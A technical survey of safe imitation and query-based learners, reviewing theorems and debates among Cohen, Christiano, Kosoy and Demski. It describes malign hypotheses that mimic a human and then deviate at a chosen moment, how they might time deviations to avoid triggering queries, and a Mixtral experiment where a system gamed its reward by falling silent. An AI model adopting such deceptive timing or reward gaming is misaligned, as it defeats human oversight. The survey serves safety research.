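The experiment does not test malign hypotheses, which is an important gap; only the theorems cover them. Every hypothesis in the experiment keeps the same twelve probabilities throughout, so none can behave well for a while and then change. The experiment tests whether the imitator can handle ordinary ignorance about a variable human while making few queries.

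### Choosing α

The designer has to set α without knowing w. Koen Holtman, another participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, used an example to work out how much the choice of α matters. He imagined 10^10 hypotheses with equal prior weight. All of them predict the human's actions correctly until some round, when every hypothesis except the true one predicts an action that kills her.

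In his first case, α is 10^−4. The hypotheses have equal weights, so the nth has 1/n of the total weight of the first n. This share falls below α after the 10,000th hypothesis, which limits the top set to 10,000 members. The imitator breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the top set. The whole top set almost certainly agrees on the fatal action, and the imitator then takes it without querying the human.

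In the second case, α is 10^−11, which is less than one divided by the number of hypotheses. Even the lowest-ranked hypothesis passes the test, so the top set contains all 10^10 hypotheses. The true hypothesis gives the fatal action a probability of zero, so the minimum is zero and the imitator queries. Holtman had suspected a flaw in the proof, but he concluded from this case that the method works when α is small enough.

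This fits Theorem 2. With w = 10^−10, the guarantee 1 − α/w is negative, and so meaningless, in the first case and 90% in the second. The smaller α also makes the limit on queries 10^21 times larger, because the limit scales with 1/α³.

Later queries can't repair a mistake of the first kind. Holtman pointed out that after the human's death, every query would return no action, and the imitator would gradually favour hypotheses in which she was always going to stop acting then. Its predictions of her would keep improving by its own measure.

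Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they offer no general way to estimate w, which depends entirely on the prior. As with Kosoy's rule, overestimating w can exclude the true hypothesis, while underestimating it only adds queries. For this imitator, if the estimate is a thousand times too low and α is set to match, the limit on queries becomes a billion times larger.

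An initial training period in which the human chooses every action also helps here, since the posterior weights at its end can serve as the prior weights in the theorems. Because C grows as 1/w⁴, raising both w and α by a factor of a thousand makes C about 10^12 times smaller. Ordinary hypotheses can gain weight quickly. In the travel agent's imitator, the leading hypothesis went from about two millionths of the weight to about 80% within 1,000 rounds, only some of which involved a query.

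According to the paper, pre-training helps little if the false hypotheses deviate one at a time, as in Christiano's construction. Malign hypotheses that deviate only after pre-training ends still limit how far w can rise.

### The same minimum as a limit on reward-seeking

An imitator is at best about as capable as the human it imitates. Developers who want a more capable system train it by reinforcement learning, in which it learns to choose actions that earn reward. To keep it from earning reward in unintended ways, they often penalise it for deviating from a base policy, a model that predicts what people would do. Developers of language models widely use this penalty, which is the KL divergence of the system's policy from the base policy.

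In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the base policy is a Bayes mixture, even one trained on perfectly trustworthy people. Any program that predicts the human can be altered so that, after some event that has never happened before, it predicts whatever actions would earn almost maximal reward. The altered program, in effect a malign hypothesis, has made the same predictions as the original so far, so the data haven't lowered its weight relative to the original's. If the alteration takes 100 bits of extra code and each bit halves the prior weight, the altered program has at least 2^−100 of the original's weight.

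The mixture contains an altered version of every program it considers, so after the unprecedented event it gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−100. A system that switches to this behaviour incurs a single penalty of about 100 bits, however long it continues. More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented events occur and stop being unprecedented, but the code needed to describe the simplest remaining one lengthens more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

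An experiment with the language model Mixtral showed part of this effect. The system played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total penalty budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), it learned to say nothing, because the student then stayed silent too and the scoring program rated empty replies as neutral. Most of the penalty came from the first few silences. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model the better teacher in about 89% of comparisons.

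The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to replace the mixture with the imitator's minimum over the top set. If the true hypothesis is in the top set, the minimum is never larger than the human's own probability. The KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the system's probability divided by the base policy's, so a smaller denominator can only increase it. Any policy within a given budget of the minimum is therefore also within that budget of the human herself. The sales representative's case shows the difference, with penalties in nats:

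| Policy | Measured from the human | Measured from the Bayes mixture | Measured from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer the discount | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Always quote the full price | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

The mixture gives the discount too small a penalty because F, which is false, has most of the weight. The minimum never gives too small a penalty, and it gives an infinite one to any action that the human would never take.

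The minimum probabilities can add up to much less than 1, so there may be no policy that always acts and stays within the budget. The system must therefore be free to decline to act, and ideally it would then ask the human. The result also depends on the imitator's assumptions, including realizability and a small enough α. Cohen and colleagues tested the failure but not the remedy, because they knew of no practical way to approximate the top set for a large model. An ensemble of trained networks might approximate it, but where catastrophes are possible, they were reluctant to endorse one without strong reasons to think it covered every relevant hypothesis.

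### Later variants and approximations

A language model has too many possible outputs to compute the minimum for each. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) solves this part of the practical problem by sampling. Its algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. It repeats this until it accepts an output, or abstains after R failed attempts.

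With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm reproduces the imitator's rule, because the chance of producing any output is the minimum over the models. More attempts reduce abstentions but lose the guarantee. In the example with F and G, a second attempt would cut abstentions from 20% to 4%, but it would raise the probability of the discount to 0.6, above the human's 0.5. The algorithm also takes the k models as given, so it doesn't explain how to find a set that includes the true one.

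Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, moved from imitation to an agent that maximises reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow for a large loss, −L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent expects that trying something new could raise its reward only a little but might lower it a lot. When the predicted value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor acts instead. The mentor also takes over at random times, with a probability that shrinks as t^(−1/3), so that the agent can learn from better strategies.

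This agent can outperform its mentors, and it needs a mentor who knows a safe action rather than a model of how the mentor would act. But its safety guarantee is narrower than the imitator's, because it covers only events that a short program could recognise. For those events, it ensures that the agent's own planning does not cause one before a mentor has.

Both designs rely on exact Bayesian weights, which no trained network has. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) bounds the error of a learned model that only approximates a Bayes mixture over environments. In an environment with prior weight w, the total squared prediction error is at most of the order of log(1/w) + κη/w. Here η is the model's excess log loss in training, in bits per episode, and κ measures how much more often the deployed agent reaches some situation than the training policy did.

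So the dependence stays logarithmic only if the approximation is extremely good. For w = 2^−20 and κ = 1, the second term is no larger than the first only if η is below about 0.00002 bits. Suwandi showed that the error is this large in some environments. He also examined the Golden Handcuffs rule for calling the mentor, and gave a counterexample in which an approximate agent agrees with the ideal one about when to defer but, in a particular environment, does not avoid a bad event that the ideal agent avoids.

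## Hypothesis classes that are infinite or lack the true hypothesis

Under strict unanimity, a learner makes at most |H| − 1 queries, which gives no finite limit when the class H is infinite. A class is infinite if its hypotheses contain a parameter that can take any value. Some infinite classes still need few queries, such as linear functions without noise and the distance to an unknown point in the plane. Others, including some that look simpler, need infinitely many.

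### The longest chain of open questions

A learner that must never be wrong has to query whenever the hypotheses in its version space disagree. In the worst case, the number of queries equals the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. For linear functions of d variables, that sequence has d inputs.

Now suppose the scientist's age cutoff for deleting files can be any number of days from 0 to 1,000, including fractions. The first file is 500 days old, and she says the program may delete it. The cutoff is then below 500 days, but it could be above or below 250, so the program must ask about a 250-day-old file. If she says yes again, it must ask about a file of 125 days, then one of 62.5 days, and so on. This sequence never ends, so the class has no KWIK bound.

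Zhang and Chaudhuri generalized this measure to learners that may make up to k mistakes, and called the result the extended Littlestone dimension. The environment's strategy is a tree in which each branching point holds an input on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. If the learner guesses, the environment declares the guess wrong and follows the branch for the other answer. If the learner queries, the environment follows a branch that it picked in advance. The dimension is the largest number m for which some tree has at least m rounds on every path with at most k mistakes. Each round is a mistake or a query, so m is the exact worst-case total of mistakes and queries for the best learner that does not randomize. With k = 0, the only path that counts is the one on which the learner queries in every round.

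The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the environment can force on the best learner that always guesses. A learner allowed that many mistakes never needs to query, but if it is allowed one fewer, an infinite class may require unlimited queries. An example is the class of functions that output yes on at most l of infinitely many inputs. A learner that always answers no makes at most l mistakes, but no finite number of queries is enough for a learner allowed only l − 1 mistakes. For the age cutoffs, no number of permitted mistakes helps, because the environment can also force a learner that guesses to be wrong forever.

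### When most inputs are random

The file ages in the chain get closer and closer to the cutoff, which the ages of ordinary files are unlikely to do. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) analysed a stream of random inputs, any number of which an adversary can replace with its own. The adversary must decide whether to replace each random input before seeing it, and it cannot falsify the answers. The learner either answers or abstains by outputting ⊥, and then sees the correct answer in both cases. Goel and colleagues count mistakes on all inputs but abstentions only on the random ones.

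In this setting, the consensus rule learns an age cutoff with no mistakes and abstains on at most about 2·ln T random inputs over T rounds. Suppose n random files have arrived. The last to arrive can be in doubt only if it is the oldest file so far that the scientist wants to keep, or the youngest that she is willing to lose. Every order of the n files is equally likely, so the chance of this is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, these chances add up to about 28. The adversary's files can only narrow the range of ages in doubt, because the answers about them are correct too.

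The adversary can still trigger a query with every file it inserts. Goel and colleagues do not count these queries against the learner, but a human would have to answer them.

How well the consensus rule works depends on the class's star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a base hypothesis and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that differs from the base on that input but on no other in the set. Christiano's construction has this pattern, since each hypothesis disagrees with the majority once. If the star number s is finite, a never-wrong learner abstains on at most about s·ln T random inputs. If s is infinite, the share of abstentions does not fall to zero for some distributions.

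For age cutoffs, s is 2. For intervals, such as "delete files between a and b days old", s is infinite, because a short enough interval can pick out any one file, however many there are. The learner has to risk some mistakes to learn intervals.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm decides when to take that risk using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes or no to each input, some hypothesis gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for cutoffs and 2 for intervals, since any interval that contains the youngest and oldest of three files also contains the one in between.

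Let ρₖ be the probability that the version space shatters k random inputs. (So ρ₁ is the probability of a disagreement on one random input.) The learner has to know the distribution of the random inputs to calculate this. It starts at level k = d and proceeds as follows:

1. For each new input, it calculates what ρₖ would become if the answer were yes, and what it would become if the answer were no.
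2. If both values are at least 0.6 times the current ρₖ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value.
3. It sees the correct answer and removes the hypotheses that contradict it.
4. If ρₖ has fallen to T⁻ᵏ or below, it moves down to level k − 1. After level 1 it follows the consensus rule.

When the learner makes a mistake, the correct answer is the one with the smaller value, which was below 0.6·ρₖ. Each mistake therefore reduces ρₖ by at least 40%, and about 2k·ln T mistakes are enough to reduce it from 1 to T⁻ᵏ.

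Abstentions on random inputs are rare for a different reason. If the version space would shatter the same k inputs whether the answer to a new input x were yes or no, then it shatters all k + 1 inputs together. For random inputs, this happens with probability ρₖ₊₁. The learner abstains only if the overlap between the two cases is at least 0.2·ρₖ, so it abstains on a random input with probability at most 5·ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ. At level k, ρₖ₊₁ has already fallen to T⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ while ρₖ is still above T⁻ᵏ, so this probability is below 5/T, which comes to about five abstentions per level over the whole run.

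Over T rounds, the theorem guarantees at most d²·ln T expected mistakes and 6d expected abstentions on random inputs. For intervals and a million rounds, those bounds are about 55 and 12, even if the adversary supplies nearly all of the inputs.

For a learner that must avoid even one disaster, 55 mistakes are far too many, especially since the adversary can choose the inputs on which they happen. The algorithm also needs the opposite feedback from a KWIK learner. Goel and colleagues point out that it needs no answers after it abstains. It does need them after it guesses, because it makes progress by finding out about its mistakes. The file-clearing program would not get those answers, since it hears from the scientist only when it asks.

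If the learner doesn't know the distribution, it cannot tell which of its past inputs were random and which the adversary inserted. Goel and colleagues handled this case for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, with mistakes and abstentions on the order of √(T·ln T) over T rounds. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extended the result to every class with a finite VC dimension d. Its algorithm combines many weak learners and has a parameter α, set between 0 and 1/3. Ignoring logarithms, it makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) abstentions on random inputs. With α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, not counting the other factors.

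Yu and Blanchard also proved that learners have to trade mistakes against abstentions. For a certain class of VC dimension 1 and any α from 0 to 1, some adversary forces either T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected abstentions on random inputs over T rounds. The case α = 0 matters most for safety. It implies that a learner with fewer than 1/32 expected mistakes over the whole run can be made to abstain on random inputs in half of all rounds, on average. Never-wrong learners can therefore avoid frequent abstentions on random inputs when the hypotheses are cutoffs, but not in general.

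The guarantee for all VC classes also assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes its inputs in advance. This is a serious restriction for a program whose actions affect what it sees next. Yu and Blanchard give similar guarantees against adaptive adversaries for some classes, including linear classifiers, but it is an open question whether such guarantees hold for VC classes in general.

### Asking a mentor before irreversible actions

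An agent that must act as well as predict faces a further problem when some actions are irreversible. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them. No learning algorithm can do well here by trial and error. An agent that can ask a mentor doesn't have to try either action blindly.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) was an early result of this kind. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent keeps Bayesian weights over a finite number of hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states. The mentor must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the best one. Under these conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible, even if the mentor's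 does not. But the upper bound on the reward the agent loses while learning grows in proportion to the number of states, and a real-world agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian weights with an assumption about similar inputs. In each round the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff μ(x, action), the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs across all rounds, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

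If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, the assumption, called local generalization, is that for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

The assumption is that if the agent does for x what the mentor would do for a similar input x′, its risk in that round exceeds the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The inputs can be any numerical description of the situation, and the assumption's plausibility depends on that description. For example, a signed contract and its last draft may differ by only a few bytes, but the scientist needs to keep only one of them, so the description would have to place them far apart.

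The product makes the goal much stricter than a low average error. An extra risk of one in a million per round adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent queries to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows.

The paper proves that, with local generalization alone, any agent whose query rate falls to zero can have arbitrarily bad regret in the worst case, even when the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe. An answer about one input helps the agent with similar inputs, but the mentor's policy can vary between regions in ways that a limited set of answers doesn't reveal.

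The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows. This class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is ever more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution. An environment with smooth inputs cannot concentrate its inputs on a single point, so it cannot produce the endless chain of file ages, and age cutoffs become learnable. Under either condition, regret and the share of queries both tend to zero.

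The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm that would do well if catastrophes were impossible, and it asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The algorithm keeps errors infrequent, and asking for help keeps each error small. As T grows, the agent has to become stricter about what it treats as familiar to limit the total risk, so it makes more queries.

The 2025 sequel by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in an environment that never restarts and may have infinitely many states. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions of regret start the comparison from the agent's current state, so an agent that has caused an irreversible catastrophe counts as performing perfectly from then on, because no action makes any difference.

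Plaut and colleagues prove that both total regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than T. The proof shows that an agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of the 2024 kind must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. But with inputs described by n numbers, the limit on regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is barely slower than T unless n is small. If we leave out constant factors, the average regret per round is T^(−1/(2n+2)):

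| Numbers describing an input (n) | Average regret after a million rounds | Rounds until it falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10^44 |

A realistic description of a patient or a street would need far more than ten numbers. The theorem therefore shows that safe learning without restarts is possible in principle, but not that it is practical. It still assumes that the agent's policy class contains the mentor's policy.

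### When every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose the program has only two hypotheses: the scientist is willing to lose any file more than six months old (P), or any file more than a year old (Q). In fact, Q is correct except for files that a running experiment still reads, which she wants to keep.

The program reaches an eight-month-old file. P predicts yes and Q predicts no, so the program asks. She says no, which rules out P. The next file is a two-year-old calibration file that tonight's experiment needs. Q predicts yes, so the program deletes it without asking. The program would also have deleted the calibration file if it had come first, because P and Q both predict yes for it.

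Agreement between P and Q is good evidence only if we can assume that one of them is right. Otherwise, they may agree just because they leave out the same thing, and here neither takes experiments into account. More data doesn't help, because Q has all of the posterior weight after the first query and the program is already as certain as it can be.

The program can't detect that its class is inadequate. It queries only when some hypotheses predict yes and others no, so at least one hypothesis survives whatever the scientist answers. The version space can become empty only if a query has more than two possible answers or someone reports a mistake.

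The KWIK limit on queries has to hold even when the true hypothesis is missing, although a designer might want the learner to ask more often in that case. A learner with two hypotheses may ask once, and then has to answer every question, even if its answers are wrong. Balsubramani notes that KWIK's other requirement, that every answer be accurate, makes no sense when the true hypothesis is missing, so one has to relax it.

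If a hypothesis class lacks the true hypothesis but its best hypothesis is never off by more than 0.1, we can require a learner's numerical predictions to be not much worse than that. Szita and Szepesvári studied this kind of problem in 2011 under the name agnostic KWIK learning, and gave algorithms for predicting numbers in this setting.

Because a yes-or-no answer cannot be slightly wrong, Zhang and Chaudhuri assumed instead that the human's answers match some hypothesis on all but at most l inputs. Allowing even one exception can make it impossible to guarantee no mistakes with a limited number of queries. Suppose there are infinitely many possible inputs and the class contains a single hypothesis, which is right about all of them except perhaps one. Any new input could be the exception, so a learner that must never be wrong has to query every new input forever. In general, a learner that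 may make fewer than l mistakes has no finite limit on its queries, even if it randomizes its answers.

If the learner may make k mistakes and k is at least l, then e·(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)) mistakes and queries together are enough, where e is about 2.72. For a million hypotheses, this gives:

| Permitted mistakes | Queries with no exceptions | Mistakes and queries with at most one exception |
|---|---|---|
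| 0 | 999,999 | no finite limit |
| 1 | 2,000 | about 5,440,000 |
| 2 | 300 | about 8,150 |
| 3 | 126 | about 1,090 |

These figures again depend on the learner seeing every correct answer. For an infinite class with Littlestone dimension d, there may be no finite limit unless the learner is allowed l + d mistakes. So a learner whose class is very nearly right can learn with few mistakes, but it can't avoid them entirely.

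### Does any realistic hypothesis have all the answers?

Alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to the consensus approach on these grounds in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He considered a learner that consults its 100 most probable hypotheses and acts only if they agree. For this to be safe, one of the 100 must be benign, and no malign hypothesis may ever predict better than that one. Otherwise the benign hypothesis may drop out of the top 100, and the learner could then act on agreement among malign hypotheses alone. Demski thought the world too large and complex for any realistic hypothesis to have "all the answers".

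Cohen argued that imitation makes realizability easier to satisfy, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models and doesn't have to model itself. Demski replied that the hypothesis class would still have to contain an exact copy of that person's brain. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningful configurations each, the class would have 10^100 hypotheses.

In the discussion below the post, Demski gave the example of a learner that models a woman called Sally. Each of its top hypotheses predicts her well in ordinary situations and is also right, by luck, about one of her quirks. A benign hypothesis is right about her opinions on flowers, and a malign one about her opinions on butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a large part of Sally's life, and the benign hypothesis loses so much weight that the learner stops consulting it. The learner would have kept consulting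 it if flowers had come up instead.

A small, steady error can do the same damage. Suppose a sales representative offers 60% of clients a discount, the best benign hypothesis predicts 50%, and a malign one predicts 60%. On average, each of her decisions multiplies the malign hypothesis's relative weight by about 1.02. After 1,000 decisions, that weight has typically grown by a factor of more than 500 million. The theorem about the imitator's top set does not rule this out, because its proof requires a hypothesis that matches the human's actual probabilities.

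Cohen replied that the limits of realistic hypotheses apply to benign and malign ones alike. If some malign hypothesis includes information about the butter, a benign one should too. The data would then favour neither, so the question would again be how much weight each kind has. He proposed reasoning about the best realistic benign hypothesis instead of the true one.

Demski answered that without realizability there may be no single best hypothesis. The ranking can keep changing forever, and no fixed size for the top set guarantees that it will always contain a benign hypothesis. Cohen agreed for an infinite lifetime, but argued that over a finite one, some benign hypothesis will be the best at the end. Its weight cannot have fallen too low along the way, because a hypothesis can hardly recover from a vanishingly small weight, so the designer can set α low enough to include it. He also expected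 an intelligent learner to generate new hypotheses, such as one that combines what it knows about butter and flowers. Demski found this a new way of looking at the problem and did not take a position.

Cohen's reply replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that, for every malign hypothesis that predicts well, the class contains a benign one that predicts about as well and doesn't have much less weight. This is more plausible than assuming the class contains an exact model of a person, but neither he nor Demski derived a guarantee from it. Cohen also acknowledged that a practical search, which cannot examine every hypothesis, might find the malign version and miss the benign one.

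### The cost of consulting many hypotheses

Demski also objected that consulting 100 hypotheses makes a system 100 times slower. A designer could train many neural networks from different random starting points and require them to agree. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe network, 44 runs would give a 99% chance of at least one. If the chance were 0.01%, reaching 99% would take about 46,000 runs. Demski doubted that the runs would be independent, since the same training procedure probably tends to succeed or fail in the same way each time.

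Cohen thought this overstated the extra work, because most of the work in learning goes into finding a good hypothesis, and a learner has to consider many others on the way. It only has to keep the runners-up instead of throwing them out. Demski answered that neural network training improves one network step by step rather than comparing a list of candidates. The earlier versions are mostly worse copies of the final one, and anything malign in the final network may already have been present in them, so their agreement would provide little reassurance.

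Cohen thought the remaining task, extracting a diverse set of models from a neural network, was a clear and perhaps tractable research problem, and that ten hours of failed attempts would be no reason to give up on it. Demski said people he knew had thought about the consensus approach for much longer and had concluded that it was unproductive.

Christiano had raised the same difficulty about Kosoy's margin rule. Kosoy replied, in part, that to attack a learner, a malign hypothesis has to make good predictions efficiently while keeping track of two accounts of the world, its own and the true one that it imitates. Kosoy concluded that an efficient algorithm can consider more than one hypothesis.

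Christiano was not convinced that this helps a designer. A malign hypothesis has to consider only a short list of possibilities, and it may deduce what it needs. The learner has to search a space broad enough to contain all of them, and he asked whether anyone knew how to write an algorithm that does this.

Kosoy had several ideas but no solution. One was to train a population of networks with added randomness. Another was to train a second network to make the opposite of each prediction, and to compare how easily the two networks learn. If the opposite prediction fits the data almost as well, the learner should query. She also pointed out that the learner doesn't have to find every hypothesis, as long as it doesn't miss the true one. If it finds a malign hypothesis that has found the true one, it might be able to recover the true one from there. She thought this was plausible but did not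 know how to prove it.

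## How many queries malign hypotheses can force

Suppose the file-clearing program starts with only two hypotheses: T, which is true and has 0.1% of the prior weight, and X, which is malign and has the other 99.9%. They make the same prediction about every file until the program reaches the only copy of a data set. X then predicts that the scientist would let the program delete it, and T predicts that she would not.

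Under Kosoy's margin rule, the program deletes the file only if X outweighs T by more than the malign mass, M = 0.999. The difference is 0.998, so the program queries. The conservative imitator with α = 0.0001 takes the minimum probability of each action over both hypotheses. That minimum is zero for every action, so it also queries. In both cases the scientist says no, which removes X.

M/w is 999 in this example, so Kosoy's limit of log₂(1/M) + M/w allows about a thousand queries, but the program makes only one. Michael Cohen pointed this out in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If a malign hypothesis has n times the weight of the true one, it still takes one query to stop it, not n. A large M/w is expensive only because it leaves room for many separate malign hypotheses that each weigh at least as much as the true one. (The imitator also consults some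 that weigh less.)

The number of queries also depends on when the malign hypotheses make their false predictions, because one answer removes every hypothesis that was wrong in that round. The table shows how many queries it takes to remove N malign hypotheses of equal weight if each makes one false prediction.

| Malign hypotheses (N) | All in the same round | At least 1% of the remainder at a time | One at a time |
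|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | about 300 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2^100 | 1 | about 6,500 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Cohen and Paul Christiano disagreed about both the row and the column.

### Whether malign hypotheses are shorter than the true one

Both of them had in mind a prior in which each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. Christiano imagined hypotheses a trillion bits long, and he would not be surprised if the shortest acceptable model of the human needed 100 bits more than the shortest effective malign hypothesis. That difference is one part in ten billion, and he thought a smaller one would be more surprising. He gave a significant probability to M/w being 2^100 or more.

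A single malign program that is 100 bits shorter than the true one has 2^100 times its weight, but one query removes it. Christiano's reply was that one such program implies a vast number of others, because anyone can pad it with extra bits. There are two ways to add one bit, four ways to add two, and so on. Adding anything from 0 to 99 bits gives

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^99 = 2^100 − 1

programs, all of them shorter than the true hypothesis and therefore heavier. At one query per second, removing them one at a time would take about 4 × 10^22 years.

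Cohen accepted the count. But if the padding does nothing, every padded copy makes the same predictions as the original, so they all make their false prediction in the same round and one answer removes them all. Padding forces more queries only if the added bits change when the false prediction comes. Christiano allowed for this by adding that the bits could be useful instead of garbage.

Cohen doubted that the malign program would be shorter. To predict correctly at first, it has to compute what the human would do. It also has to compute when to stop predicting correctly and what to predict instead. The part that computes what the human would do is itself a hypothesis, and it should be shorter than the whole program. If Cohen is right, every malign hypothesis has less weight than the true one, and a learner that follows Kosoy's rule and knows w would discard them all before the first round.

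Christiano answered that a part of a computation can be longer than the program that produces it. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi. Similarly, a short program could generate a long, detailed model of a human and then run it. He had in mind programs that simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants would work out the model of the human themselves.

This refutes the general rule that a part is shorter than the whole, but it does not show that malign programs are shorter. If some chain of reasoning compresses the model of the human so well, a benign hypothesis might use the same reasoning and leave out the false prediction. Christiano thought the whole difficulty lay in this step. If the step worked, he said, the designer could use the shortest hypothesis without further protection. Cohen replied that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case it was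 wrong.

The question is then whether a program could predict the human as well as the simulated beings do, without their aims and without much extra code. If the beings predict well only because they want to influence the outcome, a program without that motive might need extra code to match them. Christiano thought such beings would clearly prevail if programs could run for long enough, and probably in smaller models too, although he wanted someone to study the smaller models more seriously. Cohen was not convinced that a program could simulate the beings without being significantly longer.

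Cohen also argued that the claim leads to an absurd regress. If a malign hypothesis typically outweighs the true one, then data that came from that malign hypothesis should favour a second malign hypothesis over it, and so on forever. Christiano saw no reason for the advantage to repeat. The first malign hypothesis gains its weight by replacing a poor prior with a better one, which lets it identify the human's behaviour from less data. A second would have to outweigh a hypothesis that already had the better prior.

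### Where a malign hypothesis might save bits

A hypothesis that simulates a world has to specify the world's laws, where in that world the data come from, and how to extract them. Kosoy calls the last two parts the bridge rules. For our world, the bridge rules might pick out one scientist's answers from everything that happens on Earth.

A malign hypothesis might not have to specify all of this information. The simulated beings would concentrate on data that feed into important decisions, because an attack elsewhere would achieve nothing, and this narrows the search for the right location. Kosoy at first overlooked this advantage and then agreed that it could be large.

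She proposed a prior that would remove it. The learner first draws a program, with the usual preference for short ones, and then draws a random machine with many internal states. The machine supplies the bridge rules, which turn the program's output into predictions. Because every hypothesis gets a large machine, a malign one gains little by needing simpler rules.

Christiano had considered something similar, but it had trouble with giant universes that run every possible computation and leave the bridge rules to pick out the useful one. Kosoy replied that a random machine is far less likely to pick out a given program than the ordinary prior is to produce that program directly, so the trick would not help an attacker. Christiano still found the approach frightening, since any other flaw in the prior might give an attacker a similar advantage. Kosoy thought most flaws would do little harm,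 because a prior that wrongly favours some kind of universe also favours attackers who evolved in such a universe. Those attackers would tend to share the bias and aim at the wrong targets.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argued that the bridge rules give malign hypotheses no advantage at all. They compared two explanations of a set of human actions:

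- The actions are a sample from some important and exploitable world.
- Intelligent beings are broadcasting a sample from some important and exploitable world.

Both explanations use the information that the data matter. Both must also specify which important world it is and where in it the actions occur, because the beings in the second explanation can find the right place only by luck. The second explanation must also account for the beings, so Cohen and Hutter concluded that it is longer. They added that intelligence alone would not lead anyone to attempt such a scheme. The beings would also have to be willing to commit the resources it would take, even though they could never check whether it had worked.

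This is a good reply if a short program can define "important and exploitable" directly. If the definition is long, Christiano's point about pi applies again, because simulating beings who work out what is important might take fewer bits than writing the definition down. Cohen and Hutter give reasons to expect little or no saving, but they compare the two explanations in words, which is too imprecise to settle a difference of 100 bits in a trillion.

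They also argued that if the second explanation were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives. Kosoy had offered a similar argument in 2021 and later withdrew it. Christiano's objection to her version applies here too. The shortest program that predicts well on a particular computer need not describe how we think the world works, and a prior someone writes for a machine may differ greatly from our own beliefs.

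Cohen and Hutter made an argument about neural networks that does not depend on simulated worlds. Suppose a network contains one part that imitates the human and another, with its own aims, that decides whether to pass the imitation on. During training, the second part always has to pass it on. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should gradually replace the second part with something simpler or more useful. They acknowledged that the argument is not conclusive. It depends on the network's design and is harder to make when the two parts share parameters.

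Practical learners must also limit how long a hypothesis may run, which excludes many simulated worlds. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant argued that an attack on such a learner requires a gap between the computing power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control its predictions, and doubted that the gap exists. Another agreed that a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the learner that contains it, but thought such gaps were common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

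### Whether the false predictions cluster

If many malign hypotheses outweigh the true one, the number of queries depends on whether their false predictions coincide. Cohen expected many to coincide because some decisions matter much more than others, so malign hypotheses with very different aims would often make their false predictions about the same decisions. As long as a fixed share of the remaining malign hypotheses is wrong at each query, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of M/w. Only hypotheses that wait for some arbitrary, moderately important moment would have to be removed one by one.

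Christiano objected that a competent malign hypothesis would avoid a moment that many others choose. If the learner is 99.99% likely to query at the most valuable moment and unlikely to query at a less valuable one, the less valuable one is a better choice.

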